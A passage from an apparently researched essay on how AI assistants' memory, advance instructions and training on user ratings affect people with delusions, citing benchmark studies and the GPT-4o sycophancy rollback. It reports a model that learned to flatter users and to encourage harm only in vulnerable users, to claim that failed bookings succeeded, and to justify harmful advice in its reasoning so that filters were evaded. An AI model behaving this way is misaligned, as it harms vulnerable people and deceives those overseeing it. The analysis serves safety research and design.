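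*PersistBench* reports the most alarming figures. It pairs stored beliefs with neutral questions, and the median failure rate for sycophancy across 18 models was about 97%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%. But Pulipaka and colleagues built the benchmark by searching for stored notes and questions that make models fail, and they counted a failure if any one of three replies was bad. The benchmark is useful for comparing models and remedies, but not for estimating how often memory causes trouble in ordinary use.

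Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *OP-Bench* that models' scores for using personal information appropriately fell by 26.2% to 61.1% when they were given memory. Most of the 1,700 questions test for repetition or irrelevant personal details, so that range is weak evidence about harmful beliefs. A smaller set of questions, which contain a false version of the user's own history, is more relevant. GPT-4o-mini scored 68.5 out of 100 for resisting these questions without memory and between 22.2 and 26.8 with it, depending on the memory system. If the woman writes, "As you know, IT found a tracker on my phone in March," an assistant with memory may be more likely to go along with the claim. Hu and colleagues also found that models gave the notes in memory more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length.

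### Agents that write their own notes

Some newer assistants, called personal agents, choose during a conversation what to save. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested 16 models in two such systems, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. A simulated user made a dubious claim somewhere in a five-turn chat. The team then wiped the conversation, kept the agent's notes and asked three neutral questions in a new chat. A judge model scored whether the answers took the user's side, used the claim in their reasoning, treated it as fact or stretched it further. Averaged over these measures, the failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not.

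The researchers did not randomly assign which claims were saved, so an agent may have saved the claims it would have accepted anyway. However, when they compared runs of the same task, the gap in failure rates with and without a save shrank only slightly, from 32.5 to 28.4 points, so the saved note probably does cause much of the difference. Newer models fail less often. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. But in the latest generation of four model families, the rate was still 40.8% after a save, compared with 16.8% without one.

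These studies show that stored beliefs can bias later replies, but none involved people with delusions, so applying the finding to the woman is an extrapolation. It seems fairly safe, because the mechanism doesn't depend on what the belief is about.

### Keeping the assistant's side of the conversation

Bensal and colleagues varied how the assistant responded to the user's mistake in the first conversation, and traced much of the problem to how memory systems extract notes from conversations. With Mem0, the later sycophancy rate on moral questions was 43.7% if the assistant had supported the mistake and 42.1% if it had criticised it. Mem0's notes recorded the user's opinion but mostly left out the criticism. With Zep, whose notes seem to retain more of the assistant's replies, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%.

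This could undo the work of a good corrective reply. An assistant might spend an hour in March telling the woman, gently and accurately, that a click on the line proves nothing, and the assistant she talks to in April would have no record of it. Mem0's rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism, but a person with a delusion is unlikely to accept it, so the correction is least likely to be in the notes of the people who most need it.

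The team tried three remedies on Mem0 and also measured how well each preserved ordinary factual recall.

| Remedy | What changes | Sycophancy on moral questions | Accuracy on a separate recall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning | The prompt adds that notes may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's turns kept | Extraction covers both sides of the conversation | 20.3% | 75.2% |
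| Summary | A prose summary of both sides replaces the notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The last two look like clear improvements, but neither is ready for use. The researchers relabelled the assistant's turns as the user's so that Mem0 would read them. The resulting notes often merged the mistake and its correction into one contradictory opinion attributed to the user. The summaries could not be updated, so Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as old and new claims pile up. Both results still support including the assistant's replies in the notes. A system that labels each side correctly would be better, though nobody has tested one on this benchmark.

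Filtering the notes at retrieval has a bigger drawback, because it can also remove helpful notes. When Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only notes that closely resembled the new message, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful note rose from 20% to 97%. They got a better balance with an automatically optimised prompt that instructed models to sort notes by relevance and never to treat a user's beliefs as fact. Hu and colleagues tested five ways of filtering or compressing notes after retrieval, and the larger gains mostly came with worse recall.

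Mao and colleagues tried to repair the damage after an agent had saved a claim, but tested only one model, MiniMax-M3. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate on related questions was 36.3% with no correction, 33.6% when the user retracted the claim in conversation, 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the note, and 27.8% when the agent had to treat every note as unverified. After two rounds of requests, about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. A user who wants a note gone needs a control that deletes it directly, because asking in the chat may achieve very little and restarting with a clean context leaves the note in place.

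### One remark stored in three ways

Suppose that in March the woman wrote, "I haven't slept for two nights and I'm sure they're watching me. I need someone to slow me down." In April she asks, "My manager wants to see me on Friday. What should I expect?" The table shows three notes that memory extraction could have produced from the March message, each with a plausible reply to the April question.

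| Stored note | Reply in April | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Is being watched by her colleagues." | "With the surveillance going on, your manager may want to find out how much you know. Say little, and write everything down afterwards." | The reply revives a belief that she may no longer hold. |
| "Believes her colleagues are watching her." | "It's probably a routine catch-up. I know you feel watched at work, so it may seem more sinister than it is." | The reply doesn't confirm the belief, but it reminds her of it, and the note has no end date. |
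| "On 3 March, after two nights without sleep, said her colleagues were watching her. Asked for help slowing down." | "It's probably a routine catch-up. You could ask what it's about, so you have time to prepare." | The model may treat a real problem at work as a symptom. |

The third note is irrelevant to a meeting, so a good reply leaves it out. The note becomes useful if she writes at two in the morning, "The car's back." The assistant can then reply, "How much have you slept? In March you asked for help slowing down on a night like this." This reply uses her own words and request, so she may accept it more easily than a stranger's advice.

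The date also lets the software check after a few months whether the note still applies, whereas an undated note such as "believes her colleagues are watching her" could stay in memory for years. The model must mention a request for help slowing down only if she made one, because otherwise it would be inventing her consent.

Memory systems can easily turn the third kind of note into the first. In tests by Mao and colleagues, the agent's note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it in 38.8% of runs and dropped the claim's source in 25.0%. If each rewriting had the same 25% chance of dropping the source, the source would have about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of surviving five rewritings. The actual risk per rewriting is unknown, but a developer could avoid it by storing such notes as fixed text that no model may rephrase.

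The third note is also the most revealing, because it amounts to a record of a bad night. She should be able to read and delete it, and the software should ask her on a better day whether she wants to keep it.

### The framework of Morrin and colleagues

If she does keep it, she could turn the note into a rule. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, propose a framework for people with psychotic disorders that builds such rules into their care. It has four parts, and for the woman they might work as follows:

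- **Personalised instruction protocols** would tell the assistant how to treat her from day to day: "Don't help me look for signs that someone is following me."
- **Reflective check-ins** would ask her to step back at intervals: "You've written about the car on four nights this week. Was it like this last month?"
- **A digital advance statement** would set out what she wants when she is unwell: "If I haven't slept and I'm talking about being watched, slow down and remind me what helped in March."
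- **Escalation safeguards** would cover the point at which a conversation is no longer enough, for example by bringing in a trusted contact she has named.

An earlier version of the paper, *Delusions by design?*, describes the assistant in this role as an "epistemic ally" and a partner in preventing relapse. It also calls for trials and design work with patients and clinicians. For now the framework is a proposal, and its parts rest on different kinds of evidence. The memory studies suggest that an instruction could change replies substantially, since accurate notes affect them as strongly as false ones. When Bensal and colleagues stored a correct opinion, 72% to 87% of wrong answers to moral questions became right.

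An advance instruction can only work if the model receives it. A system that retrieves notes by similarity could miss "Slow down if I haven't slept" when it is needed, because the instruction shares hardly any words with a message like "The car's back". The software should store advance instructions separately from ordinary notes and insert them into every conversation.

Evidence on check-ins is thinner. Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me*, tested a chatbot that marks passages where the user's thinking seems to be changing. Each mark is linked to the user's own words, and the user can reject the interpretation. In a single-session experiment with 30 people, those who saw the marks reported more clarity about how they might change than those who used the same chatbot without them. The participants were working on personal goals, so the study doesn't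 show that check-ins would help someone with a delusion. A woman who already thinks she is being watched could easily be frightened by software that highlights and interprets her sentences, so a plain question seems safer.

### What psychiatry has learned from advance statements

For decades, psychiatric patients have been writing instructions for their future care. An advance statement records what a patient wants in a crisis, such as which drugs have helped and whom to call. In a self-binding directive, a patient asks in advance to be treated even if they object at the time. People also call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders to release him.

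Trials have mostly measured compulsory admission, in which clinicians use legal powers to take a patient into hospital. *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry* (Henderson, Flood and colleagues, 2004) randomised 160 patients in England, half of whom drew up a crisis plan with their clinicians and a facilitator. Over 15 months, 13% of that half had a compulsory admission or compulsory treatment, compared with 27% of the others. *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment for people with psychosis* (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013), a larger English trial with 569 patients, did not replicate this result. The rates were 18% with a plan and 20% without, which is not a significant difference. Some sites had not fully carried out the planning.

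In a French trial of 394 patients by Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), peer workers, who have experienced mental illness themselves, offered some patients help with writing their advance directives. Within a year, 27.0% of the patients offered this help had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the rest.

The trials suggest that advance statements can reduce compulsory admission, but that a document by itself may achieve little. Much seems to depend on who helps the patient write it and whether the staff take it seriously. An assistant could do the second part rather well, since the software can include the instruction in the model's input every time. It is less suited to helping with the writing, because a woman filling in a form in a settings menu has no one to point out that her instruction is vague, or to remind her that last time the trouble began with the sleepless nights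 and not with the car.

None of the three trials tested a self-binding directive, so they can't show whether holding people to an earlier choice helps them. The evidence that many patients want the option is better. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed survey answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder in Britain, and 82% endorsed the idea. Most of those in favour said their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. People who choose to answer such a survey may be unusually interested in the subject.

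### When the user cancels the instruction

Suppose the woman has set this instruction: "When I've barely slept and I'm talking about being watched, don't help me look for proof. Ask about my sleep and suggest I ring my sister." At two in the morning she writes, "Delete that rule. I was naive when I wrote it. This time it's real."

She may be ill, which is the situation the instruction was meant for, or she may be well and have found a hidden camera. She might write much the same words in either case. A clinician could examine her, talk to her family and look at her notes, but the assistant has only the text. The table compares four rules that a developer could adopt.

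| Rule | If she is ill | If she is well and tired of the instruction | If someone really is following her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey the present user | The instruction fails when she needs it | It ends at once | She gets full help at once |
| Delay before loosening | It lasts the night, but perhaps not a long episode | She puts up with it for another day | It could hold up help that she needs |
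| A second person must consent | It lasts if that person is available and judges well | She needs permission to change her own settings | The second person may be the one following her |
| Tighten immediately | She can get more protection the moment she asks | She may get stricter replies than she needs until the delay ends | She may meet more doubt than the facts deserve |

If the assistant always obeys what the user says now, an instruction she set in advance is little more than a reminder. A person who is only half sure may still stop when she reads her own words, but one who is certain will cancel the instruction with one message.

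Changes that make the assistant more cautious should take effect immediately, because someone who feels a bad spell coming on should not have to wait a day for them. Immediate changes don't deal with cancellations, so changes that reduce caution still need a delay. The developer has to define which changes count as more cautious. "From now on, never question that they're watching me" sounds strict, but it makes the assistant more likely to confirm the belief, so it should be delayed.

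In Mao and colleagues' tests, Hermes-Agent saved a claim in 74% of runs when simulated users presented it as a note they had written and signed, compared with 23% when they offered it as an opinion. A user in crisis could override an old instruction by writing a new one in the same official style. The software should therefore apply the delay to any new instruction that conflicts with an existing one.

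### How long the delay should be

The test for acting on a weak warning sign applies here too, with one more term for how long the crisis lasts. A delay is worth imposing when

q·s·H > (1 − q)·D,

where q is the probability that the cancellation comes from a crisis, s is the chance that the delay outlasts the crisis, H is the harm that the instruction then prevents, and D is the burden on a user who is well.

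As an invented example, suppose q = 0.2 and H = 20. A one-night delay is a small burden for a well user, so let D = 1, which makes the right-hand side 0.8. If half of these crises are sleepless nights that pass by the next day, s = 0.5 and the left-hand side is 2, so the delay is worthwhile. If they are manic episodes that last for weeks, s might be 0.02, which makes the left-hand side 0.08, and the delay does more harm than good. A three-week delay might raise s to 0.7, but being stuck with an unwanted rule for three weeks is a much greater burden. If D = 10, the left-hand side is 2.8 and the right-hand side is 8, so the longer delay also does more harm than good.

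A short delay suits a person whose beliefs intensify at night and fade with sleep. For someone with long episodes, a second person may be the better safeguard, provided the user chose both the person and the rule while well. The developer should not make a second person the default, because some users would name a controlling partner whom they could not safely refuse. For the same reason, the user must be able to remove the second person privately, after a delay and without the software notifying that person.

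A flat refusal might send her to another chatbot, so the assistant should tell her plainly what will happen: "I've recorded that you want to end the rule. It will end tomorrow at 6 p.m. unless you change your mind. I can still help tonight. Are you safe where you are?"

The delay is also easier to defend if the instruction is narrow. It can stop the assistant from confirming that someone is watching her or from helping her search for proof. It should never stop the assistant from explaining how to contact the police, find a safe place or reach a doctor. If someone really is following her, she then loses very little by waiting until the evening.

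### Whether the earlier choice should count

A critic could object that even a short delay favors the user's earlier wishes over her current ones. The woman who writes at two in the morning is an adult. English law, for instance, presumes that adults can make their own decisions unless someone shows otherwise, and a chatbot company is in no position to show it. People also change their minds for good reasons. If she had set a rule against discussing divorce and now wanted to discuss it, nobody would think her earlier wish should take priority.

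The usual reply is that she exercised her autonomy when she gave the instruction. She knows from experience how her thinking changes when she doesn't sleep, and she has planned for it, much as a person might hand over the car keys before drinking. If the assistant never follows her plans in the state they were meant for, she loses a kind of control over her life that other people have. Obeying her latest message isn't neutral either, because if she is ill, a request caused by the illness would override her own earlier decision.

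That reply is strong when she wrote the instruction freely, the instruction describes a state she has been in before, and that state matches what is happening now. The reply is weak when any of these conditions is missing, for example if her family pressed her to write the instruction, or if she wrote it while depressed and too ready to distrust herself. The divorce example does not support holding her to the instruction, because wanting to discuss divorce is not a sign of the state she was guarding against.

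The objection is also much stronger against self-binding directives in psychiatry, which can end with staff holding a patient down and injecting her. An assistant that won't help the user look for proof until the evening leaves her free to do everything else, including looking by herself. An informed choice she made while well seems enough to justify so small a restriction. It would not justify locking her out of her account or holding her to the instruction indefinitely. If she asks again the next evening, after some sleep, the assistant should end the rule and offer to help her write a better one.

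## Training on users' ratings

A rating records how a user felt about one reply, often moments after she read it, whereas an advance instruction records what she wanted while she was well. If the woman gives a thumbs-up to a message that agrees with her about the car, that rating may go into the training data for the next version of the model, where it would affect the replies other users get.

### From a tap to a changed model

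Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how this works at Meta, where users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply they love:

1. The company collects replies and notes which ones got a heart. Only about one in 1,000 does, so the team added extra hearted replies until they made up 10% of a million training examples.
2. A second language model learns to predict, from the conversation and the reply, how likely a heart is. This reward model can then score replies that no user has seen.
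3. The chatbot writes four replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the best one more probable.

A penalty keeps the new model close to the old one. In the standard form, training looks for the model π that maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is the context, y the reply, R the predicted rating and π₀ the model before training. KL measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving them. The exact solution is

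π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)·e^(R(x, y)/β).

Real training only approximates this formula, but it shows how sensitive the result can be. Suppose that in some context the model gives an agreeable but harmful reply 1% of the time and a candid one otherwise, and that users would rate the agreeable reply 0.4 higher. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e⁴ ≈ 55, raising its probability to 36%. With β = 0.05, its probability rises to 97%.

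The new probabilities depend on the input x, which includes what the user types and any notes in memory, so a model with a single set of parameters can learn to respond differently to different people. A developer can also train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, on only one person's ratings.

### Where ratings and welfare part ways

Let W(x, y) be how well the user fares later because of the reply. The developer wants a high average W but trains on R. Now compare an indulgent reply, which endorses a belief or an urge, with a candid one. Write ΔR for the difference in rating (indulgent minus candid) and ΔW for the difference in later welfare. Then

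ΔR = ΔW + d,

where d is whatever the rating adds because agreement feels good or because the harm hasn't happened yet. If indulgence is harmful, ΔW is negative, and training still favours it whenever d is larger than the harm.

Even healthy volunteers rate sycophantic replies somewhat higher, so d is probably above zero for most people. It could be much larger for a frightened person. Being believed gives the woman immediate relief, and she rates the reply three days before the quarrel with her colleagues.

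Ratings of Claude fit this account fairly well. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The team also looked for signs that harm had already happened. Ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice or judgment in a way that wasn't true to themselves, often with signs of regret.

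The contrast suggests that ratings can correct some mistakes. A user who sends a message Claude drafted and sees it go badly can complain, but a user who has taken on a false belief sees no reason to, because the belief seems like an insight. Harmful beliefs are therefore close to the worst case for correction through ratings. The data can't show that the distortion itself caused the ratings, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply.

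Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a type of reward model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 synthetic prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and the preference model was used to select the best ones. Selecting from more replies barely changed the share of harmful ones. This is a better result than users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, perhaps because the team had trained the preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But training an assistant with a reward that neither favours nor penalises harmful replies won't reduce them.

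### A harmful policy that raises the average

As an invented example, suppose 2% of users are in a state where they rate indulgent replies at 0.9 and candid ones at 0.5, while everyone else rates indulgent replies at 0.3 and candid ones at 0.7. Suppose also that indulgent replies are bad for both groups.

| Policy | Rating from the 2% | Rating from the 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour for everyone | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.696 |
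| Indulgence for everyone | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.312 |
| Indulgence for the 2% only | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.704 |

Training would not produce general flattery here, because most people dislike it. The highest-rated policy, by a margin of 0.008, is to be candid with nearly everyone and indulge the people whom indulgence harms most.

A developer who compared the candid model with the selective one in a live test would probably either miss the difference in ratings or conclude that the selective model is slightly better. If each rating is a yes or no, the test needs about 51,000 ratings per model for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.008. Splitting the results by group helps less than one might hope, because the ratings of the 2% rise from 0.5 to 0.9, which looks like the update's greatest success.

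The selective policy requires the model to recognise the affected 2% of users. If p is the probability that a given user is one of them, indulging that user adds 0.4p to the expected rating and subtracts 0.4(1 − p), so it raises the expected rating only when p is above one half. With a classifier as weak as DelusionScore, about 24% of flags would be right, and indulging everyone it flagged would lower the average rating. A large model that reads the whole conversation and a page of stored notes may well do better.

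### Models that learned to single people out

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training can produce such a policy by itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with prior safety training, and put it in four settings: therapy-like conversations, advice about a risky choice, travel and event bookings, and political questions.

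Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The team treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot on these conversations with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two replies to the same message. The retrained model held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

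When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged people who talked about drugs, theft or violence, and it left out the drawbacks when someone was wondering whether to start a harmful habit. In the booking setting, the software always returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model claimed that the booking had gone through.

The more important experiment used the therapy setting with a mix of simulated clients, each with a short profile covering age, job, history and character. Some profiles implied that the client was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and those clients rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of clients were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while advising the others properly. This could happen even without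 a profile that labelled them gullible, as long as something else in the text distinguished them from the other clients.

The team then tried to prevent this:

| Remedy | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More safety training | Mixed standard safety data into every round, up to 75% of the total | Harmful behaviour fell little, though scores on safety benchmarks improved |
| Filtering | Had GPT-4o-mini discard conversations it judged harmful, using several prompts and thresholds | Often helped, but no version was clearly best |
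| Training against the filtered cases | Used the discarded replies as bad examples | No reliable gain over discarding them |

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at catching. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that passed.

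Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original, presumably because nothing in the test questions marked the user as vulnerable. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer who checked the reasoning for signs of bad intent could easily be reassured.

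Williams and colleagues simulated the raters and wrote the vulnerability into them, so the 2% does not estimate how common vulnerable users are. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters, and each therapy conversation had only one reply. The experiment does show that when some users reward harmful replies and a cue identifies those users, ordinary training can teach a model to use the cue and give them harmful replies. Real cues are messier than a written profile, although a memory system stores something similar.

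### Hearts and thumbs at Meta

Later, Han and colleagues used real ratings to train versions of Meta's chatbot with different weights on predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million live prompts. The version with the heaviest weight got 28% more hearts. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where lonely or distressed users are most likely to be.

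The tone became more cheerful, and that version said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, because people often leave a heart as they sign off. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. The heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. That is a loss for someone in distress, because a good corrective reply depends on questions such as "What else could it have been?" According to the paper's introduction, helpfulness and safety held up, but this seems too generous because the version with 28% more hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness.

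Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, had more experience to draw on. They took the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 model versions, and considered rewarding replies that got a thumbs-up or that the user answered within ten minutes. They concluded that these signals were unsuitable for direct optimisation:

- Users tended to skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward model learned to prefer long answers to questions.
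- Thumbs-up clustered at the end of conversations, among the thanks and good-nights, so the reward model learned to favour flattery.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different balance of positive and negative ratings from others, so the reward model could score the topic and ignore the reply.
- The reward model also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

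All of these could favour a bad reply to the woman. If she has spent an hour feeling understood, she may rate the next reply higher because of that hour. If the assistant ends by telling her how perceptive she is and wishing her good night, the compliment may also raise her rating.

Nie and colleagues kept the signals only as extra scores for choosing among candidate replies for the training set. They had also learned to distrust high scores from their reward model. It rated version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but people who got version 12 engaged less deeply than before. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

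These precautions protect engagement, which was the goal throughout. A frightened person who sends forty messages in a night counts as deeply engaged. Meta's finding therefore shows only that thumbs ratings and continued chatting are unreliable rewards for a company that wants people to keep chatting. They are presumably even less reliable as a guide to users' welfare.

In another experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying emojis from earlier turns in the training conversations and amplifying them. If it copies endorsements of a belief in the same way, improving the reward would not be enough. The developer would also have to remove the old endorsements from those conversations.

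### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that besides flattering users, the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In OpenAI's account, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

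Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' feedback than to the testers' concerns and launched the model. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

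The episode is much stronger evidence against using average approval to decide whether a model is safe to release than against using thumbs ratings as a reward. The ratings' role is uncertain because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company has published no test that separates these causes. Relying on average approval is also the error in the 2% example, but here the behaviour was general enough for people to notice within days. If the model had flattered only vulnerable users, it might have stayed in use for months.

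OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, to test for sycophancy and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Asking again later

Training on long-term satisfaction seems like the obvious remedy, because a person who rates a reply a week later knows more about its effects. *RLHS* (2025) develops a version in which raters see a simulated outcome before they judge the reply. Its theoretical analysis finds that this hindsight generally makes training less likely to go wrong; in the terms used above, it reduces d.

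It shrinks d only if the person sees things differently by then. Suppose that, among the 2%, people who have recovered would rate indulgence at 0.2 and candour at 0.8, while those who are still convinced would rate them at 0.9 and 0.5. If a share k has recovered, indulgence averages 0.9 − 0.7k and candour 0.5 + 0.3k, so candour has the higher average only when k is above 0.4. A week may be long enough to recover from one sleepless night, but it is probably too short to recover from a delusion. Most of the Claude users who had adopted a false belief showed no regret, at least within the same conversation.

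The users who are harmed most may also never answer the survey. A late rating is hard to trace to a particular reply, which is one reason Han and colleagues found that long-term signals, such as whether a user comes back, are harder to model than hearts.

### Labels from clinicians

Raters outside the conversation, such as clinicians, get no relief when the assistant agrees with the woman, so they can read the exchange and judge whether the reply was safe. Williams and colleagues point out that the model also usually knows nothing about these raters, so it can't learn to exploit one rater's weaknesses. It can still learn to write replies that fool raters on average.

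One difficulty is that clinicians disagree, as the doctors who rated replies for SIM-VAIL did. An experiment by Nie and colleagues suggests that disagreement matters less for training than for testing. They had three annotators judge which of two replies was more engaging. Without training, their reward model matched the unanimous verdicts 66.8% of the time. Training on unanimous verdicts raised this to 70.9%, and training on one randomly chosen annotator's verdict per pair raised it to 71.0%. But when they tested the models against single verdicts, the improvement was almost undetectable because of the noise.

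So a developer might collect many single opinions for training and save the panels of clinicians for the test set. But engagement is a matter of taste, and Nie and colleagues warn that tasks with a right answer may need stricter agreement among raters. Judging whether a reply to someone with psychosis was safe is closer to that kind of task. Clinicians also see only the text, as the assistant does, so they can't tell whether the woman felt better in the morning.

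### Learning style but not belief

The woman's ratings may still be the best guide to how she likes to be spoken to. A developer could try to learn only that by showing her pairs of replies with the same content but different tones. Both would decline to confirm that someone has tapped her phone, but one would be brisk and the other slow and warm. Because neither reply confirms her belief, her choice can't train the model to agree with her.

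Meta's team already does roughly the reverse, discarding pairs of replies that differ too much in length or emojis so that the reward model doesn't score style as quality. Holding the substance fixed would be harder, because checking whether two replies make the same claims takes more judgment than counting emojis. The heart experiment also shows how easily a change in style can change the substance. Han and colleagues thought they had changed mainly the chatbot's tone, but it also asked half as many questions. A safe version of this method would have to treat questions, doubts and suggestions to ring someone as substance.

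Han and colleagues propose a related fix for their goodbye problem, which is to reward hearts only when the reply is already helpful enough. For a harmful belief, the equivalent would be to maximise E[R] subject to

S(x, y) ≥ τ for every reply,

where S is a safety score and τ the lowest acceptable value. The words "for every reply" do most of the work. If candid replies score 1 and indulgent ones 0, the policy that indulges only the 2% has an average safety score of 0.98 and would pass most targets set for an average. Even the strict form depends on a good S, given how much Williams and colleagues' model learned from replies that had just passed the filter.

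### Limits on what one user can teach

A developer can also limit how far any one person's feedback moves the model, partly for security. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines how a user could exploit feedback to plant false knowledge in a model that serves everyone. A cap on each account's ratings would help prevent this, but it wouldn't help with the 2%, because in a population of a million they are 20,000 people who each give one honest rating.

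Adapters trained on a single person need tighter limits. If the woman rates indulgence at 0.9 and candour at 0.5, an adapter trained only on her ratings can learn to indulge her without learning to distinguish her from other users, and the ratings of the other 98% have no influence on it. Williams and colleagues expect the effects they found to be worse in such systems. A larger penalty would limit the harm, since β = 0.4 in the earlier formula leaves the indulgent reply at under 3%, but it would suppress harmless preferences just as much. It seems better to store harmless preferences as written instructions that she can read and delete than as parameter changes that nobody can read.

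The newest methods learn from ordinary conversation instead of ratings. Nie and colleagues review several that use people's comments or the message that follows a reply. These messages contain much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If a user types, "No, I meant my sister, not my manager," she is correcting something she knows about. If she types, "No, you're wrong, they really are watching me," the sentence has the same form, and a model that learns from both will learn to give way on both. To prevent this, the developer would have to sort corrections by whether the user is in a position to know, which is the same judgement the assistant found difficult.

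This problem is more pressing when a chatbot learns quickly from new conversations, because it will presumably also learn faster to do whatever its training rewards, including agreeing with users. Meta's chatbot gained 10.6% more depth of engagement from training on its latest conversations than from training on older ones.

### Whether this silences distressed users

Much of the above means trusting some people's ratings less because they are unwell, and they could reasonably object. Others have long discounted what people with mental illness say, and if a developer drops the ratings of the 2%, the remaining 98% decide how the assistant talks to people in a state most of them have never been in. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues in general for learning what individuals want instead of averaging their preferences.

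The objection is strongest for problems that the user is best placed to report. Only the woman can report that a reply was cold, that a helpline number felt like a dismissal, or that the assistant treated a real problem at work as a symptom. Discarding her ratings would hide overcorrection in particular. Discarding ratings from every flagged user would also exclude many people who are well, since a detector for rare states is wrong about most of the people it flags.

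But using a rating as a reward is only one way to learn from it, and it is risky for the user who gives it. The same paper warns that a system that learns someone's vulnerabilities can use them to persuade that person, and that it may gradually shape the preferences it is supposed to serve. If months of agreement from the assistant have taught the woman to want agreement, her thumbs-up partly reflects the assistant's influence.

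A developer could keep all the ratings but use them differently. With the user's permission, a thumbs-down from someone in distress could go to a human reviewer instead of directly into the reward. The assistant could ask "Did I understand what you were telling me?" separately from "Was this reply good?", so that a user who believes she is being watched can report that a reply was cold without also penalizing the assistant for not sharing her belief. People who have been through psychosis or severe depression could help write the standards that others use to label replies. They know how it feels to want agreement while distressed, and what they later wished someone had said.

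## Bringing in other people

A reviewer who reads the woman's thumbs-down next week may improve a later version of the assistant, but the woman may need help from someone tonight. Other people can correct the assistant, for example by deleting a stored note that her colleagues are watching her, or they can help her directly and leave the assistant as it is. The table shows how these routes work in the products and cases described below.

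| Who comes in | Trigger | What the user sees | What changes for that user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's support staff | The user sends a complaint | A reply by email | Nothing, unless someone acts on the complaint |
| A trained reviewer at the developer | Software flags talk of suicide or self-harm | A notice that the company may alert a trusted contact | The reviewer decides whether to send the alert |
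| A treating clinician | A safety model flags a message in a supervised service | A pause and crisis numbers | The clinician decides whether the user can continue |
| A trusted contact | The reviewer confirms a serious concern | A call or message from someone they chose | They have company, but the assistant stays the same |
| A parent | Software finds signs of acute distress on a linked teenager's account | Whatever the parent decides to do | The parent can step in |
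| Emergency services | The user, a relative or a clinician calls | Strangers at the door | They may go to hospital, but the assistant stays the same |

### The report that ChatGPT never sent

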